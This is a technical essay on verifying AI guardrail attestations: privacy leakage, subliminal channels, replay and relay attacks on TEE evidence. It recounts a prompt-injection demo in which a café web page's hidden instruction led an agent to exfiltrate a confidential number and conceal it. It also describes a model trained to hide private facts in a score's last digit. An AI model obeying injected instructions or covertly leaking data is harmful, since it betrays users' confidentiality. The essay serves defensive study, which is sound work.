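Suppose a record has eight fields, each with 100 likely values. If each field is hashed separately, an attacker needs at most 800 guesses to find all eight values, whereas a single hash over all the fields would take up to 100⁸ guesses, or about 30 years at ten million a second. Kao proves, under standard assumptions, that nobody can forge these records or use one as evidence for two different events, but none of the theorems concerns secrecy. Kao leaves the encoding of each field to the system's designers and warns that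 a poor choice could disclose sensitive information. Salting each field would solve the guessing problem and keep the records the same size.

Response times also leak length, because longer answers take longer to generate. Duddu and He therefore make their model generate a fixed number of tokens, 48 for a single query, and discard the padding. Every answer then takes as long as the longest one allowed, and longer answers have to be cut off.

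The padding covers the model that answers but not the monitor that checks the output or the model that rewrites flagged text. A rewrite adds about half a minute, so anyone who can time the exchange, or read start and finish times in the record, can probably tell whether the monitor flagged the answer. Running the rewriting model every time would hide this, but it would add the same delay to every answer.

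The time of day also reveals information, because someone who knows that a patient was at the clinic at nine o'clock can look for a record stamped 09:00:14. Publishing only the hour or the date would reveal less, but it would give the provider more room to make up evidence afterwards. A compromise is to publish the hour and put the exact time in a salted commitment, which the clinic can open in a dispute.

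### Labels and identifiers

Rarer policy labels reveal more. A label that appears on a proportion *p* of records reveals log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one that appears once in 10,000 records reveals about 13 bits. A label such as "Children's cancer dosing, version 3" might point to a single hospital ward. AEX records can also list the intermediaries that changed an answer and the policies they applied, and Guan warns that these details reveal information even when the original answer stays hidden.

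The provider could publish one hash for its entire set of policies, which would be the same on every record. It could also combine rare labels into larger groups. Either way, if a rule turned out to be faulty, outsiders couldn't search the log for the answers it affected.

Some fields reveal little in one record but link many records together. An account number does this, and so does a hash of the system prompt if each clinic has its own prompt. Fifty records with the same identifier show when the clinic is busy and how often its questions fail the check. Anyone who identifies the person or clinic behind one of these records knows who is behind all 50.

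Using a different pseudonym for each session breaks these connections. The clinic can compute the pseudonyms from a secret key and the session number, so that it can later prove which records are its own. However, outsiders then can't limit how often one user makes requests or notice abuse spread over many sessions. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, an earlier system called zk-creds combines anonymity with rate limits by using zero-knowledge proofs, though this requires more complicated cryptography.

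Each πCreds credential contains a public key supplied by its holder, which helps verifiers detect replay. Reusing a key would make the credentials that share it linkable, so the holder needs a new key for each one.

**Selective disclosure** lets the holder of a record decide which fields each reader sees. The TEE puts every sensitive field in its own salted commitment and signs the whole list. The clinic can then open the verdict for an insurer and the question for a regulator, and both can check the same signature. However, the signature and the unopened commitments are identical each time, so an insurer and a regulator who compared them would know they had seen the same record. To prevent this, the clinic must give a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid signature instead of showing the signature.

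### Leaks on purpose

The leaks so far have come from careless design, but a dishonest attester might also leak information deliberately. Suppose the TEE keeps the nurse's questions from the provider, but the provider wrote part of the software inside it and can read the records that come out. That software could hide parts of a question in fields that are supposed to look random, such as salts or nonces.

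In 1983, Gustavus Simmons described this problem with a story about two prisoners. A warden lets them exchange signed messages on condition that he can read everything. The prisoners hide a second message in the signatures, which still verify normally. Simmons called this a **subliminal channel**. It is possible because many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, so a message has many valid signatures and the signer can choose among them.

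One defence is to give the attester no choice over those values. If the clinic supplies the nonces and salts, its software can recompute every commitment and reject any record that doesn't match. For signatures, the strongest remedy is a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. Ed25519, which AEX requires implementations to support, normally computes its "random" number from the private key and the message. But a verifier can't check this without the private key, so it still has to trust the signing program.

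A closed format removes other places to hide information by fixing the order of the fields, listing the permitted values for each, and allowing only one way to encode them, with no comments or extensions. Adding a field requires a new version of the format and an update to every verifier. A dishonest attester can still pass information through its timing or by choosing when to fail, but this is slow and more likely to attract attention.

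None of this stops a leak through a value that is supposed to carry information. Breckenridge and colleagues tested such a leak with a credential that rates someone's knowledge of electronics from their Amazon purchases. The attacker supplies the model and trains it to hide a private fact in the last digit of a score out of 100, where 0 and 5 stand for the fact's two possible values. The false score must stay within five points of the original model's so that it looks reasonable to the person it describes.

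The leak was weak under these conditions. Guesses based on the score were right about the person's gender 55–65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were right about whether the person had bought a particular toy 45–55% of the time, which is no better than chance. Without the five-point limit, accuracy was 97–100% for gender and 85–95% for the toy.

Breckenridge and colleagues treat the weak result as a lower bound on what an attacker could do, not as strong evidence of privacy. They expect free-text explanations to leak much more and warn that leakage adds up when many credentials are based on the same data. For instance, if each score were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 scores would be right about 85% of the time.

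A guardrail's risk score could leak in the same way, and the attestation that the measured guardrail produced it would still be correct. Among other remedies, Breckenridge and colleagues suggest using a coarser scale, which also makes the credential less informative, and removing irrelevant details before the model sees them. They consider removal the most reliable, because a model can't leak a patient's gender if it never receives it. But some details are relevant to the check, as pregnancy is to many drug doses.

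### Letting the user see what was disclosed

Some disclosures are necessary. A provider that can't see its users' questions still has to investigate failures and misuse, and an agent has to send information to outside services to do its work. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping user data inside the TEE unless the system first "declares" it by recording its exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read.

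In the CORDE prototype, the model and the log run in separate TEEs. Before releasing anything, the model's side sends a declaration to the log and waits for confirmation. Each user's declarations are numbered consecutively, and the log signs the latest number when the user asks for the records. If it signs 40 and the user receives only 39 records, one is missing. The user also checks that the model's side writes to the log they are reading, since the provider could otherwise keep a second log for entries it wants to hide.

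Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with invented data. A user gave an agent a confidential reference number, told it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent it, then replied with only the opening hours. Because the log contained the full outgoing request, the user could discover the disclosure, but only after it had happened.

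The user then reported the incident without revealing the number. A second agent, running inside the TEE, read the saved conversation and wrote a short report for the provider. It traced the leak to the instruction on the web page and followed its own instructions to redact the number, but nothing in CORDE guarantees that it would. The system declared the report before sending it, so the user and the provider saw the same text. If the report had included the number, the user would have found out from the log.

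Across 723 benchmark tasks, declarations increased the average completion time by only 0.44%, and all 13,402 requests to outside tools matched a declaration. Shiina and colleagues also made the log fail deliberately and checked that the affected requests were not sent out. They tested a prototype and say that their tests aren't a formal security proof.

Their threat model assumes that the provider won't use hidden encodings, such as declaring an encrypted message that only it can read. They argue that the provider would avoid this because others could inspect the record later. This seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect, but it doesn't help against a provider that expects nobody to look. The benchmark tasks averaged more than 18 tool calls each, so a clinic that ran ten similar tasks a day would have over 180 declarations to read daily.

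Another approach is to limit what each report can contain. Shiina and colleagues describe a system from OpenAI, Private Safety Processing, that reviews prompts and responses automatically and releases only predefined safety signals of limited size. They note that the total disclosed over repeated reviews is still an open problem. For example, a signal with eight possible values carries up to three bits, so 1,000 reviews could reveal up to 3,000 bits, about as much as a short paragraph. CORDE doesn't limit this total either, but it would let the user see each signal.

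### What an investigator needs

If a patient is harmed, a regulator will want to know the question, the answer, the exact score, the rule that applied and the time to the second. A public verifier needs none of this to confirm that a known guardrail ran and returned "pass". Removing these details protects patients but would leave the regulator unable to determine what went wrong.

One compromise is to publish the verdict, the hour and the guardrail's measurement, and to put each remaining field in its own salted commitment. The clinic can open the relevant commitments for a named investigator, who checks them against the original signature. This prevents both the clinic and the provider from changing the committed details after the complaint.

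Someone has to keep the salts, and whoever does may have a reason to lose them. A provider facing a lawsuit, or a clinic that had ignored a warning, might claim to have deleted its copy. If both keep copies, either can open the record, but the salts can be stolen from two places. The TEE could also encrypt the salts to the regulator's public key and include the result in the record. The regulator could then open the record without anyone's cooperation, but anyone who stole its private key could open every record, and the encrypted field would be a convenient place for a subliminal channel.

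Opening a commitment is also irreversible. An investigator who has the message and its salt can pass both to a journalist, who can check them against the public record. Without the attestation, the clinic could dispute that a leaked conversation was genuine.

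## Replay of earlier attestations, and what a session identifier must do

Anyone with a copy of the clinic's record can send it again, however well its fields are bound and salted. In a **replay** attack, the attacker presents a genuine earlier attestation as evidence about a later interaction. The signature still verifies because the attestation hasn't been altered.

In the simplest case, the provider shows an old record for a new request. For example, when the nurse repeats Monday's question on Thursday, the provider resends Monday's answer and record.

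A provider can also show one user's record to another. Suppose two clinics ask the same question within a minute of each other. The provider runs the guardrail for only one and sends both the same answer and record. The record is seconds old, so checking its age wouldn't reveal the reuse.

Audit results can also go out of date. If the provider audits its model in January, retrains it in March and still shows the January score in June, the score is genuine but describes a model the nurse no longer uses.

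Reusing a record that binds both question and answer is mostly harmless if the guardrail applies fixed rules to the text alone, since it did approve that answer to that question. But the fact-checking guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested searches the web, so its verdict could change when a regulator publishes a warning about a drug mentioned in the answer. The assistant may also have seen more than the question, such as earlier messages about a patient's kidneys. And a provider that replays records can leave the guardrail off without anyone noticing. A provider with an honest reason to reuse checked answers can do so openly by having the TEE sign a new record that gives the time of the original check.

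### One run for each acceptance

In 1997, the computer scientist Gavin Lowe set out a hierarchy of guarantees for authentication protocols. The one that rules out using a record twice is **injective agreement**. To apply it to the clinic, call each occasion on which the TEE handles a question and signs a record a *run*, and each occasion on which a clinic accepts a record for a session an *acceptance*. Let *D* be the data on which the two sides must agree. Injective agreement requires a function *f* that assigns a run to every acceptance *a*, such that:

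- *f*(*a*) took place before *a*;
- *D*(*f*(*a*)) = *D*(*a*), so the TEE and the clinic have the same data;
- if *a* ≠ *b*, then *f*(*a*) ≠ *f*(*b*), so no run supports two acceptances.

Without the last condition, the guarantee is only *non-injective* agreement. A signature over all the right values is enough for this, because an accepted record must have come from some run with those values. But the signature does not prevent two clinics from accepting the same record, which would give two acceptances for one run.

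The strength of the guarantee depends on *D*. Unless *D* includes a random number that the clinic generated for the session, the provider can prepare a record in advance, use it only once, and still meet all the conditions.

Audit scores are an exception, because many readers are supposed to accept the same score. Non-injective agreement is enough for these scores, as long as *D* includes the hash of the model the provider is currently serving.

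### Nonces, clocks and counters

RFC 9334 lists three ways to show that evidence is fresh: nonces, timestamps from synchronised clocks, and epoch IDs, which a central service sends to everyone at intervals. Other designs use counters or expiry dates.

| Method | What it needs | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce from the clinic | A live exchange, and a list of nonces still awaiting a record | A new signature over an old check; old records, if the clinic ever repeats a nonce |
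| Timestamp | Clocks that agree, including one the provider can't set | Reuse within the permitted delay, including with other users |
| Epoch ID | A trusted broadcaster whose messages arrive on time | Reuse within the same epoch |
| Counter | Stored state on both sides that nobody can roll back | Records made in advance; reuse with a verifier that keeps a separate count |
| Expiry date | A clock, and a sensible choice of lifetime | Any number of uses before the date, even if the facts have changed |

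A nonce gives the strongest protection against old records, because the clinic doesn't have to trust anyone's clock. The clinic adds each nonce to a list when it sends the question and deletes it when it accepts a record. The list stays short if the clinic also deletes nonces that go unanswered past a time limit. A service that sends 100 questions a second and waits up to five minutes for each answer stores at most 30,000 nonces, or about half a megabyte at 16 bytes each. If several servers share the work, they must look up and delete a nonce in a single step, or two of them could accept the same record.

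With timestamps, the provider can make a record without hearing from the clinic first, but the clinic has to allow for slow networks and clocks that are out of sync. If the clinic accepts records up to two minutes old, the provider can use one record for every clinic that asks the same question in those two minutes.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, use a counter to protect AI agents. Their system keeps a sequence number for each agent's context, meaning its stored history and intermediate results. When the agent calls a tool, it signs the request together with the current number, and the program that enforces the policy rejects the request if the number no longer matches. After each step, the system also extends a hash chain:

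*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ *σ* ‖ *result*),

where *σ* is the signature on the request that led to the step. A request signed at one point in the conversation therefore can't run at a later one. Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about how permissions pass from one prompt to the next, but none of them concerns replay, so this protection rests on the check itself.

The check works only if the stored number survives. An operator that can restore an old snapshot of the machine, as the strongest attacker in Schnabl and colleagues' threat model can, also restores the old number, and old requests become valid again. Counters are also predictable, so while the guardrail was still on, a provider could have prepared record number 42 for a common question before the clinic asked anything.

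Designers can combine these methods. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a prototype for agents that sign documents and software changes with keys in a security chip. Each conversation turn starts a new session with its own access token, which carries the agent's identity, the user's exact request, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures. The expiry time limits how long a stolen token is useful. The software counts signatures with a number that only goes up, which also lets it refuse an approved call that arrives a second time before the token expires.

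### What a session identifier needs

A session identifier names one interaction. It can be the clinic's nonce or a hash of the nonce and other values. It must meet four conditions, and an old record can pass verification if any of them fails.

The identifier must be among the bytes that the TEE signs. If it is in an unsigned header, the provider can take Monday's record, replace its identifier with Thursday's, and send it on. The signature will still verify because it doesn't cover the identifier.

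The session identifier must also contain randomness from the relying party. If the provider alone chooses the identifier, it can reuse Monday's for Thursday's session. The clinic could reject identifiers it has seen before, but this wouldn't protect a second clinic that never saw Monday's. Randomness from the TEE doesn't solve the problem either, because the clinic can't tell that the random value in an old record is old.

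Identifiers must not repeat, so they have to be long enough. If there are *N* possible values and the clinic picks them at random, the chance that at least two of *k* sessions share one is about

1 − e^(−*k*²/2*N*).

This probability reaches one half when *k* is about 1.18√*N*. For 32-bit identifiers, *N* is about 4.3 billion, so *k* is about 77,000. A clinic asking 200 questions a day would reach that number in just over a year.

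The provider can replay an old record only if its identifier matches the new session's and its content fits the question. With 32-bit identifiers and 77,000 old records in storage, the chance that the next session's identifier matches one of them is about 1 in 56,000. But an outside verification service with ten million sessions a day would have over 11,000 matching pairs daily. With 128-bit identifiers, which add 12 bytes to each record, the chance of any match among a billion sessions is below 1 in 10²⁰. The random number generator must also work properly, because even long identifiers repeat if the clinic restores its server from a backup and the generator repeats its earlier output.

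Finally, the verifier must compare the signed identifier with the one it stored when it opened the session. A programmer could easily compare two values from the provider instead, such as the identifier in the record and the one in the message around it, but those two also match in a replay.

### A verifier that never compared the nonce

Project Veraison is an open-source verifier that follows the RFC 9334 model. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (August 2026) reports that the code for one kind of TPM evidence did not make this comparison.

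The experiment used an emulated TPM. Veraison opened a session and issued a nonce, and the TPM signed the nonce as part of its quote. Veraison checked the signature and compared the quote's software hashes with the expected ones, but it never compared the quote's nonce with the one it had issued. An attacker who had captured one good quote could present it unchanged in a new session, and Veraison would return "affirming", its verdict for acceptable evidence. The attack would still work after the machine's software had changed, as long as the key and the expected hashes in Veraison stayed the same.

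The omission was hard to notice because Veraison copied the new session's nonce into its signed verdict. Anyone reading the verdict would see the right nonce beside "affirming" and might assume that Veraison had checked it.

The repair adds one line of code to pass the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, where a short new policy compares it with the session's nonce. With both changes in place, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a new one.

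The policy also has to reconcile the two text encodings in which the nonces arrive. The encodings differ in two of their 64 characters, so a direct comparison would wrongly reject about 74% of honest quotes with 32-byte nonces (1 − (62/64)⁴²). An engineer who saw that many false rejections might be tempted to switch the check off.

The study also examined the source code of five Veraison schemes. The two for TPM evidence lacked the comparison, and the three for other platforms had it. The experiment ran only one of the TPM schemes, so the finding about the other comes from reading the code. The experiment used an emulated TPM, but this doesn't weaken the main result because the fault was in the verifier's logic. The affected code is a reference scheme, not a production service.

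The maintainers received a report on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. The change doesn't include the policy that compares the two values, so an operator would still have to supply one.

### Identifiers for an agent's actions

An AI agent may prescribe several drugs in one conversation, and it needs evidence about each prescription. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) presents a proof of concept in which the agent can't carry out such actions itself. Instead, it submits each intended action to a central program called the hub, which returns a random *intent identifier* and a list of the evidence it requires. For a prescription, the evidence comes from the patient's record, a drug-interaction service and a register of licences. Each source signs its finding together with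 its own name, the intent identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that no required evidence is missing, and applies its policy.

The hub issues the identifier and relies on the evidence, so the identifier contains the relying party's randomness. Evidence for one patient's prescription fails if the agent presents it for another's. The identifiers in the paper's examples have only four hexadecimal digits, presumably to keep them readable. With real identifiers that short, the chance of a repeat would reach 50% after about 300 actions.

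The hub's listed checks don't include marking an intent as used. If a hub followed the list literally, an agent could submit the same evidence twice before it expired and obtain two prescriptions. The agreement would then be non-injective. Cancelling each intent after its first use would fix this.

A session identifier also doesn't replace the other bound values. In the paper's example, the interaction service signs a statement that its check was clear, but the signed fields don't identify the drug or the patient. Unless the service gets those details from the hub, a compromised agent could request a check on a harmless drug and attach the result to an intent for a dangerous one.

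Facts can also change between the check and the action. Salfeld-Nebgen points out that a doctor's licence might be revoked just after the register confirmed it. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk, and a second check immediately before the action reduces it further.

### A session value in every attestation

Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BVI*, use a session identifier to protect people from callers who falsely claim to represent a bank, a fraud that voice cloning has made easier. The recipient's handset picks a 128-bit nonce *n* and sends it to the caller. The caller signs a hash of the nonce, the bank's identity, the time, a key for this call, and a value *c* that identifies the channel carrying the call. The session identifier is

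*sid* = Hash(*n* ‖ *c*).

Phone companies along the route can add attestations of their own. Company *j* signs

Hash(*bank* ‖ *c*ⱼ ‖ *sid*),

where *c*ⱼ is the hashed calling number as that company observed it. An attestation from an earlier call contains a different *sid*, so nobody can move it to this one. The handset can also gather the attestations for one *sid* and compare the numbers in them. If two companies report different numbers, something between them rewrote the caller's number.

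The design meets all four conditions. The caller signs the nonce, the handset chooses it, its 128 bits make the chance of a repeat negligible, and the handset checks it, among other things, before showing the call as verified. Pothapala and colleagues ran 27 automated tests on the program that stores the records, including three on replayed credentials, and all passed. They simulated the route through the phone network, so the tests provide little evidence of how the protocol would work with real companies.

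### Replaying a Proof-of-Guardrail record

In Jin and colleagues' design, the platform signs a hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), that covers the question and the answer but no session identifier. Suppose the guardrail approved an answer in March and the provider kept the answer and its record. The provider could then stop using the TEE and resend both whenever the same question came up, and the three basic checks would still pass in October. The design makes a fresh attestation for each input, but the clinic cannot tell a fresh attestation from a stored one using those checks.

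According to the paper's appendix, the chat version of the prototype uses the shorter form *d* = Hash(*r*), so an old record verifies for any question. Long answers usually repeat enough of the question to make a mismatch noticeable, as in the paper's example about investing $20,000 in a new cryptocurrency token. But a short answer such as "Yes, that dose is safe" would fit many questions.

None of the simulated attacks in the paper replayed an old attestation. On the project page, Jin and colleagues tell users to obtain the attestation document and then check the signature chain, the measurement and the hash of the response, but they don't mention comparing a nonce or a time. The signed document includes a timestamp, so a careful client could reject old attestations, but it could still accept one that the provider had made for someone else a few seconds earlier.

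Amazon's Nitro platform supports a stronger check. According to documentation from Anjuna, a company that sells software for TEEs, a request for a Nitro attestation can include a nonce, which should come from a secure random source and be new each time. The sample document on the project page has no nonce field.

This weakness is in the published design and instructions, and it doesn't show that a live service is exposed. Sahara AI's *ClawGuard*, a web page from the software's developer, describes the software as a research prototype, not a finished production system.

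To prevent replay, the program *f* that runs the guardrail could sign *d*′ = Hash(*n*, *x*, *r*), where *n* is a nonce that arrives with the question. The platform's own nonce field would also work, but only if *f* controls it. A nonce shows only that the TEE signed after the clinic chose it, so without that control the provider could keep the March answer and request a new signature over it with October's nonce, seven months after the check ran.

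### Audit results after the model changes

The protocols that Schnabl and colleagues list don't prevent replay, but a live user is still partly protected. The user's software creates a new encryption key for each session and sends it in a form that only the TEE can read, so a reply recorded in another session wouldn't decrypt. But if the nurse asked the same question twice in one session, the machine's operator could resend the first encrypted reply, unless the software also numbered its messages.

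The encryption doesn't help once the nurse shows the signed statement to someone else, because nothing in the statement identifies the session.

The main defence against an outdated audit is the TEE's check of the model's hash, which prevents a provider from using a January audit score for a model it retrained in March. A nonce would be unsuitable here because the provider would have to repeat the audit for every reader.

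The hash doesn't prevent a provider from choosing which audit of a model to show. Suppose the same weights produced toxic output for 2.4% of prompts in January and for 6% in a harder test in June. Both log entries would be genuine, and the provider could show only the January one. Readers therefore need to search the log for later results, or auditors need to give their scores expiry dates.

The scheme also lets a provider audit a compressed version of a model while serving the original, which helps when the original doesn't fit in the TEE used for the audit. A TEE can compress the model and attest that the smaller version came from it. In the prototype's tests, the compressed Llama model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases and the uncompressed model in 2.6%. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test differed more, at 51.4% for the compressed model and 58.9% for the uncompressed one, though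 the runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A score for the compressed version is therefore only an approximate guide to the model the nurse uses.

### Checking a record months later

Suppose that in October a regulator investigates an answer the nurse received in March. The clinic's nonce doesn't prove the date of the answer to the regulator, so the regulator needs an outside timestamp.

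The regulator also has to confirm that the record belongs to the disputed visit, and the clinic may be the party with something to hide. If it ignored a warning in March, it could hand over the record and nonce from another patient's session, since a random number doesn't identify a patient. To rule this out, the clinic's software can include the visit in the session identifier from the start:

*s* = Hash(*label*, *n*, *clinic*, *visit number*).

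The provider receives only *s*, which is unpredictable because *n* is random. In a dispute, the clinic reveals *n* and the visit number, and the regulator recomputes *s*. As with a salted commitment, the clinic can't open *s* to a different visit.

Pothapala and colleagues prepare for later disputes by publishing evidence when a call ends. The caller's software writes an entry to a blockchain under the bank's identity and *sid*, and nobody can overwrite that entry. It commits to the audio and the reported route. The system also keeps old public keys with the dates on which they were valid, so that earlier entries can still be checked after a key changes. The audio commitment is useful only if someone has kept a recording.

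By October, the record from March and the certificates behind it may have expired. The regulator should check whether they were valid in March, using evidence of the date that doesn't come from the provider alone. Rechecking the record doesn't violate injective agreement, because the regulator is examining the original session, not opening a new one.

The clinic should keep the original evidence as well as the verifier's verdict. With the unrepaired Veraison scheme, every stored verdict would contain the correct nonce for its session even if the quote was a replay, so the mismatch would be visible only in the original quotes.

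Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use an attestation in court to show that the model driving at a given time had passed an audit. The audit result alone wouldn't show which model was driving, so the operator would also need a record from the journey with the model's hash and an identifier for that journey.

### Conversations that fork or shorten

The question "And for a child?" has no clear meaning without the messages before it. If one identifier covers a whole conversation, the provider can take the record from the third turn and replay it at the seventh, when the nurse asks the same follow-up about a different drug. Each turn therefore needs its own nonce, and the TEE should also sign a hash of the conversation so far:

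*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ).

Many chat services let users edit an earlier message and continue from there. If the nurse goes back to the third turn, the conversation has two fourth turns. A verifier that relies only on a counter will either reject one of them or accept a record from the wrong branch. The history hash distinguishes the branches once their messages differ. If the nurse only asks for another answer to the same question, the history is identical, so the nonce has to distinguish the two runs.

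In long conversations, a service may replace the early messages with a summary to save space. The model then answers from the summary, while the history hash still refers to the full messages. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) notes that binding stored data to the exact conversation history prevents its reuse in other sessions, but can invalidate legitimate data when a service shortens a conversation or switches models.

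The TEE could sign the shortening step, linking the hash of the old history to the hash of the summary, so that later records build on the summary. A regulator could then trace a record back to the original messages, if someone had kept them. The signature would show which text replaced which, but not whether the summary was accurate. If the summary left out the patient's pregnancy, the guardrail would have approved the dose without that information, even if every later record was fresh and belonged to the right session.

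## Evidence from the wrong machine or from a compromised one

A nonce shows when a machine signed its evidence, but not whether the nurse's question went to that machine. Suppose the provider runs the audited model and guardrail in a TEE on one machine, but answers most questions from a cheaper server that has neither. When the clinic asks for evidence, the cheaper server can carry out a **relay** attack by passing the nonce to the machine with the TEE and sending back its reply.

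| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinic | Cheap server | A new nonce *n* |
| 2 | Cheap server | Honest machine | *n* |
| 3 | Honest machine | Cheap server | Sign(*n*, measurement) |
| 4 | Cheap server | Clinic | The same signed evidence |
| 5 | Clinic | Cheap server | The nurse's question |
| 6 | Cheap server | Clinic | An answer that no guardrail has checked |

The evidence in step 4 is genuine. The chip maker's certificates lead to the right root, the measurement matches, and the nonce is the one the clinic just sent.

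The damage a relay can do depends on what the evidence covers. If the honest machine signs every question and answer, the provider can't get a signature without submitting that answer to the guardrail, so a relay mainly lets the provider read the question on the way. But the clinic gets this signed record only after it has sent the question, which is too late if the question is confidential. A relay completely defeats systems that attest once, when the connection opens, because the clinic then trusts everything that arrives over that connection.

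A **diversion** attack is similar, but doesn't need a dishonest server. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two TEEs that run identical software on different machines, so their measurements match. An attacker who controls the network redirects the clinic's connection from one to the other. This may do no harm if both machines are sound, but the second could be in a building where the attacker can open its case.

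### Tying the evidence to the encrypted channel

The nurse's question travels over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. In the opening handshake, the clinic's software picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, and the server picks a secret *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both can then compute *g*ˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't. They derive their encryption keys from this shared secret and the messages exchanged so far. The server also signs the handshake with the private key that matches the public key in its certificate.

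A relay involves two connections, one from the clinic to the cheap server and one from there to the honest machine, and each has its own keys. The honest machine can therefore expose the relay by signing

Sign(*n*, measurement, Hash(channel keys)).

The clinic compares the signed hash with a hash of its own keys, and in a relay the two differ. The cheap server could avoid the mismatch by passing a single connection straight through to the honest machine, but then it could not read or answer the encrypted data it carried.

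As with the other signed fields, the measured program has to compute this hash itself. Otherwise the cheap server would supply the hash of the keys it shares with the clinic.

If the hash covers keys that both sides have just generated, it also shows that the evidence is fresh. Some designs instead tie the evidence to a key that the server keeps for months, and these still need the nonce to prevent replay.

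### Before, during or after the handshake

A machine can produce its evidence at three points, and the point determines which keys the evidence can cover. The last column of this table follows the summary in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, a set of slides by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet from July 2026.

| Evidence produced | What it can cover | Attacks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Keys that existed before the connection | Replay, diversion |
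| During the handshake | Nonces, the server's public key, the early keys | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | The keys that encrypt questions and answers | None |

The entry for relay comes from a formal analysis that the same researchers presented at the IETF's 125th meeting in March 2026. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) examines seven values that a server might place in the signed evidence during the handshake: two kinds of client nonce, the server's public key, a value called the early exporter, and three combinations. The early exporter depends only on the client's first message, which the client sends before any server has contributed anything.

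They used ProVerif, a tool that, like Tamarin, treats the cryptography as unbreakable and looks for attacks in the order and content of the messages. The property they tested was

Client(*ev*, *k*) ∧ Server(*ev*, *k*′) ⟹ *k* = *k*′.

If a client accepts evidence *ev* on a connection with secret *k*, and a server produced *ev* on a connection with secret *k*′, then *k* must equal *k*′. A relay breaks this rule by carrying evidence from one connection to another.

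TLS derives its secrets in stages, so the property has three versions. In G1, *k* is the shared secret *g*ˣʸ. In G2, it is the client's handshake key, which encrypts only the client's last handshake message. In G3, it is the key that encrypts the client's application data. The researchers proved that G3 implies G2 and G2 implies G1. Sardar (2026) reported in a message of the same title to an IETF mailing list that all the values the researchers had tested fail even G1, and therefore also G2 and G3.

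If evidence covers only a nonce, an attacker can relay it without a stolen key, as in the attack in the first table. Evidence that covers the server's public key is harder to relay because the attacker also needs the matching private key. According to the July slides, an attacker could get that key if someone outside the TEE supplies it while the system is running, or if a bug leaks it.

Sakurai considers the second case much less worrying. If the server's key never leaves the TEE and the software has no relevant bugs, an attacker can obtain the key only through a physical attack. The view that applies to the clinic depends on who generated the key. Providers normally hold the private keys for their own website certificates, and a provider that copies such a key into a TEE still has the original. The clinic therefore needs evidence that the measured program generated the key and can't export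 it.

The analysis covers only ordinary handshakes in which the server proves its identity and the client doesn't. It leaves out connections that start from a key the two sides already share. These limits don't weaken the attacks on the designs it covers.

Software developers have since accepted much of it. The flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential AI system, on both AMD and Intel hardware, according to the vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos* (VulDB). *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, an individual Internet-Draft by Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), reports that in July the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable prototype, one criticised draft was withdrawn by its authors, and Edgeless Systems published a security advisory. The list of vulnerable systems also includes Meta's private AI service.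 Sardar notes that the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed that service without formal methods and had not found the relay.

The researchers first proposed changing the handshake so that it achieves G2. By July they argued that this isn't enough, because G2 doesn't cover the key that encrypts the nurse's question, and that attestation during the handshake can't do better. They recommend producing evidence after the handshake. The clinic can then also ask for new evidence during a long connection, but its software must hold back the question until the first check succeeds.

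Sardar is a co-author of the proposed standard for attestation after the handshake, so he isn't a neutral judge of the alternatives. The reported attacks are easier to trust, because the models are public and a peer-reviewed conference has accepted the paper. The case for the recommended replacement is weaker. The July slides list no attack against it, but they present no proof that it is secure.

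### Binding a service without changing it

Most providers already have a working TLS service and would prefer not to rewrite it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, TLSLatch, that adds attestation from outside the service. TLSLatch works with a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds an entire operating system.

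To read the nurse's question while the genuine service goes on answering it, an attacker must be able to pass as the service, which usually means having its certificate key. The attacker also needs either a running TEE that the clinic would accept or a copy of the secret that the evidence is tied to. Several older designs use the certificate key as that secret, so stealing it is enough.

TLSLatch instead ties the evidence to the server's half of the current handshake, *Y* = *g*ʸ, which is new for each connection.

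1. The clinic's software sends its first TLS message as usual. A small program on the clinic's computer, the gate, holds back everything after that.
2. The server replies with *Y*. A second program, the observer, runs inside the virtual machine, sees *Y* leave and checks that it belongs to a live connection there.
3. The hardware signs evidence containing *b* = Hash(server role, group, *Y*), where the group is the mathematical setting for *g*.
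4. The gate computes *b* from the *Y* that the clinic received. If the values match and the evidence is good, it releases the held data and drops out of the connection.

A cheap server can read the question only if it sends its own *Y*′, whose secret it holds. The observer won't attest *Y*′, because it attests only values it has observed leaving the virtual machine. If the cheap server forwards the genuine *Y* instead, it lacks the secret *y* and can't decrypt what follows.

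Gu and colleagues give a written proof, which no tool has checked, that an attacker who has stolen only the certificate key recovers a secret of *ℓ* random bits with probability at most 2^(−*ℓ*) plus a negligible amount. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's evidence, that *y* and the keys derived from it stay inside the virtual machine, that the gate works, and that TLS itself is secure. It doesn't cover connections that resume an earlier session or send data before the handshake finishes.

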